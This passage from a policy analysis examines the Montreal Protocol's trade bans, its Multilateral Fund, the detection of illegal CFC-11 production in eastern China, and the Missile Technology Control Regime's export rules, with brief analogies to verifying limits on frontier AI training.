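The ban on exports came later and was weaker at first. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's 1987 text of *Article 4*, only developing-country parties had to stop exporting to non-parties from 1993. Industrial countries could keep selling, but the sales counted against their own allowance. In London in 1990, the ban was extended to all parties, with the same starting date. The 10-tonne sale in the example above would therefore be illegal from 1993 unless the buyer had an exemption. An exempt sale would still count towards the seller's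 consumption, because Article 3 makes no exception for exempt buyers.

Non-parties could easily have avoided a ban on bulk chemicals alone by exporting refrigerators filled with CFCs, because the treaty does not treat the gas inside a finished product as a controlled substance. Article 4 therefore required the parties to draw up a list of products containing CFCs or halons and to ban imports of them from non-parties. The list includes refrigerators, air conditioners, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulating foam boards. A party that formally objected to the list did not have to apply it.

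The parties also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards that electronics companies had cleaned with a CFC. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/27*, from 1992, the parties asked their expert panel whether such a ban could work. A year later, in *Decision V/17*, they concluded that it was "not feasible" for the time being, and they never adopted one. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but can't tell from a clean circuit board whether it was washed with one. The same difficulty would arise with AI. Governments can stop a shipment of chips, but they would find it much harder to identify software or a drug design produced with a forbidden model.

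Article 4 restricts technology exports less strictly than trade in goods. Parties must discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties "to the fullest practicable extent", which leaves each government a lot of discretion. The rule on public money is firmer and bars governments from offering new subsidies, aid, loans, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Neither restriction applies to technology for recycling the chemicals, destroying them or developing substitutes.

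A country that has not joined the treaty can be exempt from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules and has supplied data to prove it. The 1987 version of this exception covered only imports from such a country, and the London version added exports to it. Colombia was the first country exempted by name. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B*, the parties exempted it from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until its membership took effect. The exception makes the bans easier to defend as environmental rules, because they depend on a country's conduct rather than its membership.

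The bans also apply to countries that have joined the treaty but not accepted a later addition to it. For each chemical, a "State not party" includes any state that has not agreed to the controls on that chemical. A government that ratified the 1987 text but not the London Amendment therefore counted as a non-party for the chemicals added in London. This renewed the pressure to join each time the parties extended the list.

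### Barrett's tipping point

Barrett argues that the trade bans changed governments' incentives to join. A country could otherwise have stayed out, benefited from other countries' ozone protection and kept trading as before. Under the bans, staying out meant losing more trade as more countries joined, until joining became the better option even for a government that cared nothing about the ozone layer.

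Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, work through an example with five identical countries. Their model is about tariffs and any shared benefit, such as a stable climate, and they cite the ozone treaty as a real case with the same structure. In ozone terms, each country that gives up CFCs provides 2 points to every country, including itself. A country that refuses keeps 5 points but forgoes the 2 it would have provided itself, so it ends up 3 points better off. Free trade between two countries is worth 3 points to each. A trade ban removes those points for every pair of one member and one outsider.

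| Payoff to one country, by how many of the other four have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade ban: join | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| No trade ban: stay out | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Trade ban: join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade ban: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without a trade ban, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. In every column, a country gets 3 more points by staying out than by joining. All five therefore stay out and get 17 points each, although each would get 22 if they all joined.

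With a trade ban, a country's best choice depends on how many others have joined. When two others have joined, it gets 15 points by staying out and 12 by joining. When three have joined, it gets 14 by staying out and 17 by joining. The tipping point in this example is therefore three members, after which every remaining country wants to join. Once all five are members, nobody wants to leave. But it is also stable for nobody to join, because the first country to do so would lose all its trade and drop from 17 points to 2.

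The tipping point depends on how valuable trade is compared with free riding. In the model it equals half the number of other countries, plus the gain from free riding divided by twice the value of trade with one partner. Here that is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5, so a country joins once three others have. If trade with each partner were worth only 1 point, it would be 2 + 3/2, or 3.5, and a country would join only after all four others had. The tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so a minority of equal-sized countries can never tip the rest. Proposals to sell AI chips only to parties rely on the same mechanism and so also need a majority, although in practice a few countries with most of the trade could have more influence than a majority of small ones.

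The table leaves out leakage. In Barrett's 2016 version of the model, set out in lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021), some of the pollution that members give up moves to outsiders as long as trade is free. A trade ban stops this but sacrifices the gains from trade. Leakage helps explain why the threat of a ban was believable. A ban normally hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt the threat. But governments that had closed their own CFC factories would not want the business to move abroad, so they had a reason to enforce the ban.

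Reaching the tipping point still requires some countries to join first. Barrett and Dannenberg propose a clause that keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough countries have joined, so that early members risk nothing. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, and could not take effect until at least eleven members, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it.

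The two researchers tested such a clause on students at two German universities, who played the game for money in groups of five. In one version, a single vote imposed the trade penalty on everybody. In the other, the penalty took effect only if the number of votes reached the tipping point, and those who had voted for it then had to cooperate. When trade was worth a lot, 19 of 20 groups tried the penalty under each rule. Of those, 15 cooperated successfully under the single-vote rule and almost all did under the threshold rule. When trade was worth less, all 20 groups tried the penalty under the single-vote rule, but fewer than half cooperated. Under the threshold rule, only three-quarters tried it, and they succeeded. Governments may not behave like students in a card game, but the results suggest that a threshold makes countries less likely to try a trade penalty and more likely to cooperate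 if they do, and that a trade threat without a threshold can leave everyone worse off.

### Whether the bans changed decisions

The bans on trade with non-parties were in force as law. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Act 1993*, for example, prohibited exports of bulk chemicals to non-parties from April of that year, except to countries the parties had found to be complying. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/3*, also from 1993, the parties instructed the Secretariat to inform non-parties that the restrictions applied to all of them. Barrett wrote in 2009 that the parties had never needed to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough, which is true if "impose" means punishing a stubborn outsider until it gives in.

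Some countries outside the agreements submitted data, and in some cases may have kept their consumption down, to protect their trade. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17C*, the parties gave them until 31 March 1993 to show that they were complying and so avoid the export bans for the time being. Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had not finished ratifying the London Amendment, submitted their figures for 1992, and in 1993 the parties extended their exemption on condition that they did the same for that year. Years later, Kenya, Bolivia, Ecuador and several others obtained similar exemptions under a further amendment. But the first four countries were already on their way to ratifying, so they are weak evidence that the bans persuaded governments to join that would otherwise have refused.

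The best statistical evidence comes from the order in which countries joined. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models ratification as a game in which each government decides every period whether to join, and uses the actual dates to estimate whether one country's decision speeds up or delays another's. Barrett and Dannenberg report its finding that early ratifications of the ozone treaty caused others to follow, and that the trade restrictions were the reason. The tipping model predicts this pattern, whereas in an ordinary free-riding problem one country's ratification should make the next country less eager to join.

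Ratification dates, however, do not show why a government acted. Wagner's model accounts for general improvements in science and substitutes by allowing membership to become more attractive over time. It is harder to rule out that governments copied their neighbours or gave in to diplomatic pressure, either of which would produce a similar pattern. Brack studied the role of the trade rules in the treaty and found that the negotiators later disagreed about the rules' main purpose.

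The trade bans also do not explain why the first members joined. The United States expected to gain even from acting alone, so it did not need a threat. Barrett's model fits the later members better, especially countries that used modest amounts of CFCs and imported them. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals when the treaty began. Once the manufacturers' home countries had joined, an importing country that stayed out had few places left to buy from.

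The role of trade restrictions is less clear for the most recent amendment, the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to the news site allAfrica, although its ban on trade with non-parties does not start until 2033. Some may have joined early because they knew the ban was coming. After thirty years of a treaty that worked, it may also be that most governments no longer needed the threat.

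### Why India and China joined

Neither India nor China signed the Protocol in 1987. It gave developing countries easier terms but no firm promise of money. Both countries wanted refrigerators for a growing middle class, and CFCs were the cheap way to make them.

India and China had about two billion people between them in 1990. At the 0.3 kilograms a person that the treaty allowed them, they would have consumed around 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986. If they had stayed out of the treaty, they could have consumed well over that amount and made the cuts elsewhere largely pointless.

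In London in 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing ones, meaning the extra costs that the treaty causes. The fund can pay to replace a factory's machinery so that it can make refrigerators without CFCs, but it does not pay for a factory that the owner would have built anyway. Industrial countries contribute according to the United Nations' own budget scale. They set the fund at $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if additional countries joined, with India and China mainly in mind.

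Besides money, India worried about becoming dependent on foreign companies for the substitutes, according to the Stimson Center, while industrial countries worried about protecting those companies' patents. The London Amendment committed the parties to transfer the best available substitutes quickly. It also stated that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on receiving the money and the technology, which gave them a defence if the donors failed to provide either.

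Control over the fund also mattered. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from industrial ones. Decisions need a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set terms or approve spending alone. The chair alternates between the groups every year.

China joined the Protocol in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The Stimson Center credits the fund with attracting China, and the dates support this, since both countries had refused the 1987 terms and accepted the London ones. The dates also fit Barrett's account, because the ban on imports from non-parties was already in force, and India joined about six months before the ban on exports to non-parties began. Both countries had the offer of payment and faced the threat of trade restrictions when they joined, so the dates don't show how much each contributed.

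Barrett thinks that the fund and the trade bans were each necessary for the other to work. The fund ensured that a developing country would be no worse off for joining than if the treaty had never existed, and the bans ensured that it would be worse off if it stayed out. The bans alone would have looked like rich countries forcing poor ones to pay for a problem they had not caused, while a country offered only compensation could have held out for more money.

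The numerical example above shows how the trade rules and the fund combine. If the fund paid each country 4 points for joining, a country with two others already inside would get 16 points by joining and 15 by staying out. The tipping point would fall from three to two. In the ozone case, the money came from countries that expected to gain far more than they paid. Contributions to the fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023, less than 1 per cent of the $1.1 trillion in worldwide benefits that Sunstein estimated.

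The delay gave the funding time to take effect. Developing countries had to freeze their CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010. Industrial countries could produce somewhat more than their own limits allowed in order to supply them. The gases controlled later follow the same pattern. Rwanda, for example, stopped using CFCs in 2010 and is due to give up hydrochlorofluorocarbons in 2030. allAfrica reports that it will cut HFCs by 10 per cent by 2029 and 80 per cent by 2045. Barrett stresses that rich and poor countries had the same end goal, whereas the Kyoto Protocol placed no limit on developing countries' emissions.

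### The fund's 2026 replenishment

The parties replenish the fund every three years. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. The previous replenishment, for 2024 to 2026, was a record $965 million, according to the Rwandan news site KT Press, so the total has fallen by 28 per cent. Only $360 million of the new total is fresh contributions, and the other $335 million is carried over.

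The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion over the three years. The agreed sum is 57 per cent of the lower figure and 41 per cent of the higher one. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had asked for about as much as last time, which was also below the panel's range.

This weakens the bargain that brought developing countries into the treaty. They accepted limits on the understanding that others would pay the extra cost, and with the trade ban on HFCs still more than six years away, the fund is the parties' main inducement to reduce them. The CFC phase-out is not at risk, because the money is for eliminating hydrochlorofluorocarbons and reducing HFCs. The panel expects the need to remain at $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030 to 2032, then drop to $600 million to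 $700 million for 2033 to 2035. Any conversions that countries postpone for lack of money will therefore add to the cost of an already expensive period.

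## Illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China

The Montreal Protocol's limits apply to figures that governments report about themselves. For about twelve years, those figures left out a large quantity of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to form the bubbles in insulating foam. All parties had agreed to stop making it by 2010, and they had reported almost no production since 2006. But the Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11* estimates production of between 320,000 and 700,000 tonnes from 2007 to 2019. World production had peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s.

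Scientists discovered the breach by measuring the air, mostly thousands of kilometres from any factory.

### A gas that declined too slowly

CFC-11 keeps entering the air long after production stops because it leaks out of old foam and cooling equipment. Scientists call this stored gas the "bank". As the bank empties, emissions should shrink and the concentration in the air should fall faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the decline had instead slowed. At NOAA's remote measuring stations, the concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

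Emissions can be estimated from that slowdown. CFC-11 lasts for about 57.5 years on average, so roughly 1.7 per cent of it breaks down each year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by 0.85 per cent a year, so new emissions were replacing about half of the gas that broke down. By 2015–2017 the concentration was falling by only 0.4 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about three-quarters. In the team's fuller calculation, average annual emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 tonnes in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes in 2014–2016.

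A change in high-altitude winds could also have slowed the decline, by altering how quickly CFC-11 reached the stratosphere, where it breaks down. But most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, so new emissions should widen the difference in concentration between north and south. That difference grew by 50 per cent after 2012, and the team could not reproduce the growth in simulations that held emissions constant. The simulations did suggest that changes in the winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

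Demolishing old buildings was another possible source, since it releases CFC-11 from their insulation. But the bank of CFC-11 in existing products would have had to leak twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier to explain the measurements. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

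### Tracing the emissions to Shandong and Hebei

The first clue to the location came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. Every autumn since 2009, the concentrations of several industrial gases there had risen and fallen together as air arrived from eastern Asia. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

Hawaii is too far from China for measurements there to show which province the emissions came from. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air blows over them. The researchers explained in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out which pattern of emissions would best explain the spikes. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which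 accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces.

Nobody has located the rest. It may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, because large areas of the world have no station close enough to measure regional emissions.

Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, in a single year. The global figures below come from that study, which corrected for the effect of winds, and the regional figures come from the Korean and Japanese stations.

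| CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | Peak years | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56,000 ± 5,000 | 69,000 ± 5,000 (2014–2018) | 52,000 ± 5,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,200 ± 1,500 | about 15,000 (2014–2017) | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The global figures are uncertain by about another 10,000 tonnes because nobody knows exactly how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere. An error in that lifetime would shift all three figures in the same direction, so it affects the totals more than the rise and fall between them.

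The stations also recorded carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Eastern China emitted more of it than expected after 2013, and these emissions then fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that factories in the region were making CFC-11 as well as using it.

The breach was larger than the rise in emissions. Without new production, emissions should have kept falling after 2010, and in 2014–2018 they exceeded that expected level by 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year. Much of the CFC-11 used in foam also stays there for decades. Allowing for this, Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018.

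### What investigators found in the factories

Air measurements can point to the province CFC-11 is coming from, but not to the factory. Campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) contacted Chinese foam companies. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported that eighteen companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, and that executives said this was common practice. One company representative, quoted in Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*, said local officials telephoned before inspections so the factory could shut down. Another factory kept a stock of the legal alternative "just for show".

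New York Times reporters found much the same in Xingfu, a Shandong town with about 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment. Their article, *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* (2018), which Pulse Kenya republished, quotes a refrigerator manufacturer who chose the cheaper foaming agent because "that's how we survived". Officials arrived during the interview and ordered his factory to close.

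The price difference was partly a result of the treaty. The main legal foaming agent in China was HCFC-141b, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, and its price rose as China cut the supply to meet the treaty's requirements. New energy-saving rules also required better insulation in buildings, which increased demand for foam. A Shandong environment official wrote that the rising price had pushed some manufacturers back to black-market CFC-11. One supplier told EIA that HCFC-141b cost about $150 a tonne more than CFC-11. Fines for illegal production, sale or use ranged from $750 to $150,000.

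EIA's evidence comes largely from what companies and traders said about their industry, and some of them may have exaggerated. David Sherry, a British expert on ozone chemicals who had worked in China, doubted that foam factories could account for so much CFC-11 so suddenly. EIA later sent foam samples from some of the companies to a laboratory, which confirmed the presence of CFC-11. The tests are stronger evidence than the interviews, but they do not show how much of the industry used CFC-11.

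### Why the official figures missed it

A government can report only the production it knows about and is willing to disclose. The illegal producers in Shandong often had no commercial registration, and some moved regularly. Trade licences were also easy to evade. One seller told EIA that exporters needed no licence for CFC-11 once it was mixed into the liquid ingredients for foam, and another company said it could label such mixtures as HCFC-141b.

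Some officials knew about the illegal production at least two years before scientists published their findings. In 2016, a Shandong environment office described "quite vigorous illegal production" of CFC-11. The province had closed fifteen illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical between 2013 and 2015. One plant that closed in 2012 had made 1,100 tons of CFC-11 in eleven months.

China's national authorities doubted that the problem was large. A centre under the environment ministry argued in the state-owned China Daily that the country's consumption of legal foaming agents matched its output of foam, which left no room for significant use of CFC-11 (Hou 2019, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*). That calculation depends on the figures for legal agents, which could have included illegal gas if companies were labelling CFC-11 mixtures as HCFC-141b.

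In the second half of 2018, Chinese authorities checked 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten of them, and destroyed two production sites along with 29.9 tons of the gas. From 2010 to mid-2018 they had seized 84 tons, about a thirteenth of what the plant that closed in 2012 had made by itself. These amounts are tiny compared with the estimates of illegal production, although a seizure includes only what is on the premises when inspectors arrive.

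### The non-compliance procedure

The treaty has a formal procedure for handling breaches. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a party that doubts whether another is meeting its obligations can write to the Secretariat with supporting evidence, and the Secretariat must forward the complaint to the accused party within two weeks. The Secretariat can also raise a problem it finds in a country's data, and a party can report itself. An Implementation Committee of ten parties examines the case and seeks an amicable solution. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A meeting of all the parties then decides what to do.

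UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* (1991), a draft by the treaty's legal experts, set out three responses to a country's non-compliance. The parties can offer help with data, technology and money, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. They adopted the list in 1992.

Russia is the best-known example of how parties to the Montreal Protocol deal with non-compliance. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. They restricted its CFC exports and made foreign funding depend on its progress, and Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. The other parties had leverage because Russia had declared its breach and needed money to end it.

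The procedure was much less suited to CFC-11 in China, where the illegal producers were hiding from their own government, which disputed the scale of the problem. EIA (2021) complains that the treaty relies on countries to report their own non-compliance, though they often have little capacity to detect it, and has not funded regular environmental monitoring. The stations that detected the breach belonged to scientific networks that would have measured CFC-11 anyway.

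The parties responded with two decisions that did not name China. In 2018, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* asked the parties' expert panels to investigate the emissions and every party to report anything that might have contributed to them. A year later, *Decision XXXI/3* asked any party that found it had exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances "without undue delay". It also encouraged governments to stop companies from diverting feedstock into illegal production, and asked scientists to identify gaps in atmospheric monitoring.

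The response was mild, but emissions fell. Montzka and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017. The fall came too early to be explained by the pandemic. It is less clear how much the scientists' discovery contributed, because by the time they published, the crackdown in Shandong had already begun and China had tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride four months before, in January 2018. Publicity probably strengthened the existing campaign. China also promised to build its own network of monitoring stations, and it developed laboratory tests for CFC-11 in products.

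The damage should be small if the fall lasts. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking it for decades, but Montzka and colleagues expect this to add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine that other gases put into the atmosphere.

### HFC-23 and the remaining blind spots

A similar discrepancy now affects HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable, but they can save money by releasing it. During the parties' meeting in November 2026, KT Press reported concern that countries' declared emissions do not match estimates from atmospheric measurements. According to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, civil society organisations asked the parties to improve monitoring of HFC-23 and close regional gaps in coverage. A factory is still less likely to be caught if no monitoring station is downwind of it.

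### Why the air gave the producers away

CFC-11 is unusually easy to monitor from a distance. It has no natural source, lasts for decades in the atmosphere, and is carried by wind across borders to instruments that can detect changes of about one part per trillion. Even if a government keeps inspectors out of a factory, it cannot stop the factory's emissions from reaching Hawaii. The ban also made illegal production easier to detect because reported production was close to zero, so scientists did not have to separate illegal output from a large legal output.

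Unlike CFC-11 production, training an AI model leaves nothing in the air for a foreign laboratory to measure. Outsiders may be able to detect a data centre's electricity use and heat, but these are also present when it runs existing models for customers. The finished model provides some evidence, but only if its owner releases it or lets outsiders use it. An agreement to limit training would therefore depend much more on access to data centres, records of chips and people willing to report violations.

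Monitoring for frontier AI would need to work faster than the monitoring that detected the CFC-11 emissions. Illegal production probably began around 2007 and emissions rose after 2012, but scientists did not publish their findings until 2018, partly because they needed several years of data to separate new emissions from changes in the winds. That delay was tolerable because each extra tonne of gas did only a little more harm. If the danger is a single training run that produces an uncontrollable system, discovering it six years later would be of no use.

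## The missile regime's rules and the dispute over drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) restricts what its partners sell, not what they make, so it has no equivalent of the stations that detected illegal CFC-11. Its rules consist of a few pages of guidelines and a long list of goods. The main dividing line in both comes from American officials' 1983 estimate of what a crude nuclear missile would look like. Since 2018 the United States, which led the design of the rules, has repeatedly loosened its reading of them, mostly to help its companies sell large drones.

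### Seven suppliers and a quiet announcement

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States helped countries including India, Brazil and Pakistan with space and research rockets. It became warier in the late 1970s. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya tested missiles between 1978 and 1980, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy, and India launched a space rocket six years after testing a nuclear device. Friendly countries could be a problem too, since Taiwan's missile allegedly used American technology obtained through Israel. This history comes from *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a 2025 brief by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who wants to loosen the rules drastically.

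American officials considered helping only countries that kept their rockets peaceful, but aspiring space powers would not or could not separate rockets from missiles, so the officials turned to export controls. Ronald Reagan adopted these in November 1982 in the White House directive *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), which replaced guidance from 1964. American controls would have achieved little if other suppliers kept selling, so the United States opened talks with the rest of the G7. The seven had agreed on the main terms by 1985 and announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

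The founders negotiated in confidence and announced the result with little publicity. Richard Speier, a Pentagon official who took part, wrote a first-hand history of the talks in 1995, but for years only a small original printing circulated. Karako offers two explanations for the low profile. The founders wanted to coordinate their own laws against particular missile programmes, which did not require the worldwide recognition that a treaty on nuclear weapons seeks. Some were also lukewarm because their companies stood to lose sales. European governments worried in particular about red tape for their joint space programme, which moved rocket parts across several borders before each launch. Whether or not anybody intended it, the secrecy also meant that the countries the rules would restrict knew too little about the negotiation to organise against it.

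Reagan's directive also treated missiles like the warheads they might carry rather than the aircraft they might replace. A fighter aircraft can deliver a nuclear weapon as well as a missile can, but governments regularly sell fighters to their allies, and the regime has never covered crewed aircraft. The question of whether to treat a delivery system like a warhead or an aircraft came back thirty-five years later in the dispute over drones.

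### Where 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres came from

Under the regime's rules, the most sensitive missiles are those that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. In a history quoted by CSIS, Speier traces both numbers to a Pentagon working group that met on 3 June 1983.

The weight came from a staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the distance on Korea, the most compact region to which it expected such missiles to spread. A launcher well behind the border there needed a range of about 300 kilometres to reach targets well beyond it. The group also proposed an accuracy of 10 kilometres, since a 20-kiloton bomb that missed a sprawling city by more than that would do much less damage.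 Today's definition uses only payload and range.

In 1987 the Soviet Scud was the only widely exported ballistic missile above the threshold, so the threshold suited the founders. The group did not expect to stop a determined government altogether. It proposed banning sales of complete missiles and missile factories, and perhaps major subsystems, so that a country would have to do the difficult work of building its missiles from smaller pieces.

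### The guidelines

The MTCR guidelines follow the same logic. They are strictest on whole missiles and the means of making them, and more permissive on parts.

| What the buyer wants | Category | What the exporting government should do |
|---|---|---|
| A production facility for Category I items | I | Refuse |
| A rocket, cruise missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, or a major subsystem such as a rocket stage | I | Refuse except on rare occasions |
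| A rocket or drone that can fly 300 km but only with a lighter load | II | Decide case by case |
| Listed parts, materials, machines and software | II | Decide case by case |
| Goods that are not on the list | None | Require a licence if it has told the exporter of a possible missile use |

The "strong presumption" of denial in the second row applies whatever the buyer's purpose. If a government does approve such a sale, it must first obtain binding promises from the buyer's government and take responsibility for making sure that the buyer uses the item only as stated. The bar on selling production facilities, in force "until further notice", has no exception for rare occasions. A country that buys a factory can become a supplier itself.

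The presumption of denial also applies outside Category I. If a government judges that a buyer intends to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, it should presume denial for any item on the list and for missiles of any size.

The guidelines list six factors for case-by-case decisions: the general risk of spreading weapons of mass destruction, the capabilities and aims of the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the item would help develop a delivery system, the likely end use, other relevant agreements, and the risk that terrorists might obtain the item. The guidelines don't specify how much weight each factor should get, so two conscientious governments could disagree about the same application.

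If an item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's government must promise not to modify or copy the item, or change its stated use, without the exporting government's consent. It must also promise not to pass the item, a copy or anything derived from it to anyone else. No international inspectors check whether it keeps these promises.

The last row of the table is the catch-all control. If officials have told an exporter that unlisted goods may be meant for a missile that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter who learns of such a use without being told must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require one. The partners added this rule later, and an older text of the guidelines published by the Federation of American Scientists does not contain it. The rule addresses buyers who choose goods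 just below the technical limits, but it works only if officials have good intelligence or exporters are honest, and a company can avoid the duty to notify by not asking how its goods will be used.

### Steel, powder and winding machines

The list is the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), which is 82 pages long. Most of it covers Category II items, most of which have ordinary industrial uses.

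The entries include spherical aluminium powder, which is a fuel for solid rocket motors and is also used to 3D-print metal parts. Filament winding machines wrap resin-soaked fibre around a mould, a method that works equally well for making light, strong rocket motor cases and gas cylinders. Maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, is used in motor cases, aircraft landing gear and machine tools. A buyer with a secret missile programme can give a plausible civilian reason for wanting any of them, and Karako mentions cover stories that ranged from farm implements to medical prosthetics.

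Changing two words in an annex entry can bring far more lawful trade under control. A part "specially designed" for a missile counts only if it has no other function. "Designed or modified" is broader and covers parts made for a missile even if they have other uses. The annex's example is a titanium-coated pump that could also handle corrosive liquids in a chemical plant. "Usable in" is broader still and covers any memory circuit built to a military specification, because it could work in a guidance system even if nobody designed it for one. The annex excludes technology that is already public, a gap that matters more for software than for physical goods such as steel.

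### Trading payload for range

A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so a seller could describe a powerful missile in terms that keep it below the threshold. Under the annex, governments should therefore consider how far a system could fly if its user reduced the payload to gain range.

Suppose a company advertises a missile that carries 1,000 kilograms for 250 kilometres. On the advertised figures, it exceeds Category I's payload threshold but not its range threshold, so it is not in Category I. The missile weighs 1,000 kilograms empty and holds 4,000 kilograms of fuel. A government wants to know how far it would fly with a 500-kilogram warhead.

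| | 1,000 kg warhead | 500 kg warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at launch | 6,000 kg | 5,500 kg |
| Weight once the fuel has burned | 2,000 kg | 1,500 kg |
| First weight divided by second | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Range | 250 km | about 350 km |

A rocket's final speed is proportional to the logarithm in the fourth row, and over short distances its range is roughly proportional to the square of that speed. The lighter load makes the missile about 18 per cent faster and so extends its range by about 40 per cent. The calculation ignores air resistance and is only a rough guide, but 350 kilometres is well above the 300-kilometre threshold. The missile therefore belongs in Category I, and the government should presume denial.

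Fuel can also be traded for payload. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Long Bow* describes a planned South Korean drone that ran into trouble because its user could replace some of its 2,000 kilograms of fuel with a 500-kilogram warhead and still fly it more than 300 kilometres.

The annex defines range in a way that blocks other ways around the limit. Governments must assume full tanks, no wind and the trajectory that carries the vehicle farthest, and ignore restrictions such as the reach of a radio link. For a drone, they count the one-way distance at its most fuel-efficient speed, even though most large drones are built to return. A drone designed to circle over a border for a day and fly back therefore counts as having a very long range.

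### Consensus without a staff

All the partners meet once a year under a rotating chair, and their representatives consult every month in Paris. The regime has no secretariat, so the French foreign ministry distributes its papers. According to the US government's *MTCR Annex Handbook* (2017), the partners do not make licensing decisions as a group.

If Germany refuses to sell a winding machine to a buyer it distrusts, an Italian company could take the order. The partners therefore exchange information about the licences they refuse. They also follow a "no undercut" policy, which CSIS describes as committing all partners to refuse an item once one of them has refused it. The policy protects a cautious government from losing business to a less cautious one. It is slightly at odds with the guidelines, which leave every transfer to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

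Small technical changes can still pass under the consensus rule. The only change marked in the March 2024 annex concerns maraging steel, and Russia was a partner at the time. However, the United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025) identifies Russia as the partner most likely to obstruct contested changes.

Countries can also pledge to follow the guidelines without joining. By 1993 Israel, China, Russia, Hungary and Romania had done so, according to the NonPro Archive's *MTCR Formed* (1987). Russia and Hungary later became partners, while Israel and China remain outside. A country that only pledges helps to restrict supply but has no vote on the rules and does not attend the meetings where partners share intelligence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) suggests that full membership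 also lends legitimacy to the long-range missiles a country already has, which may have influenced India's decision to join in 2016.

### American sanctions

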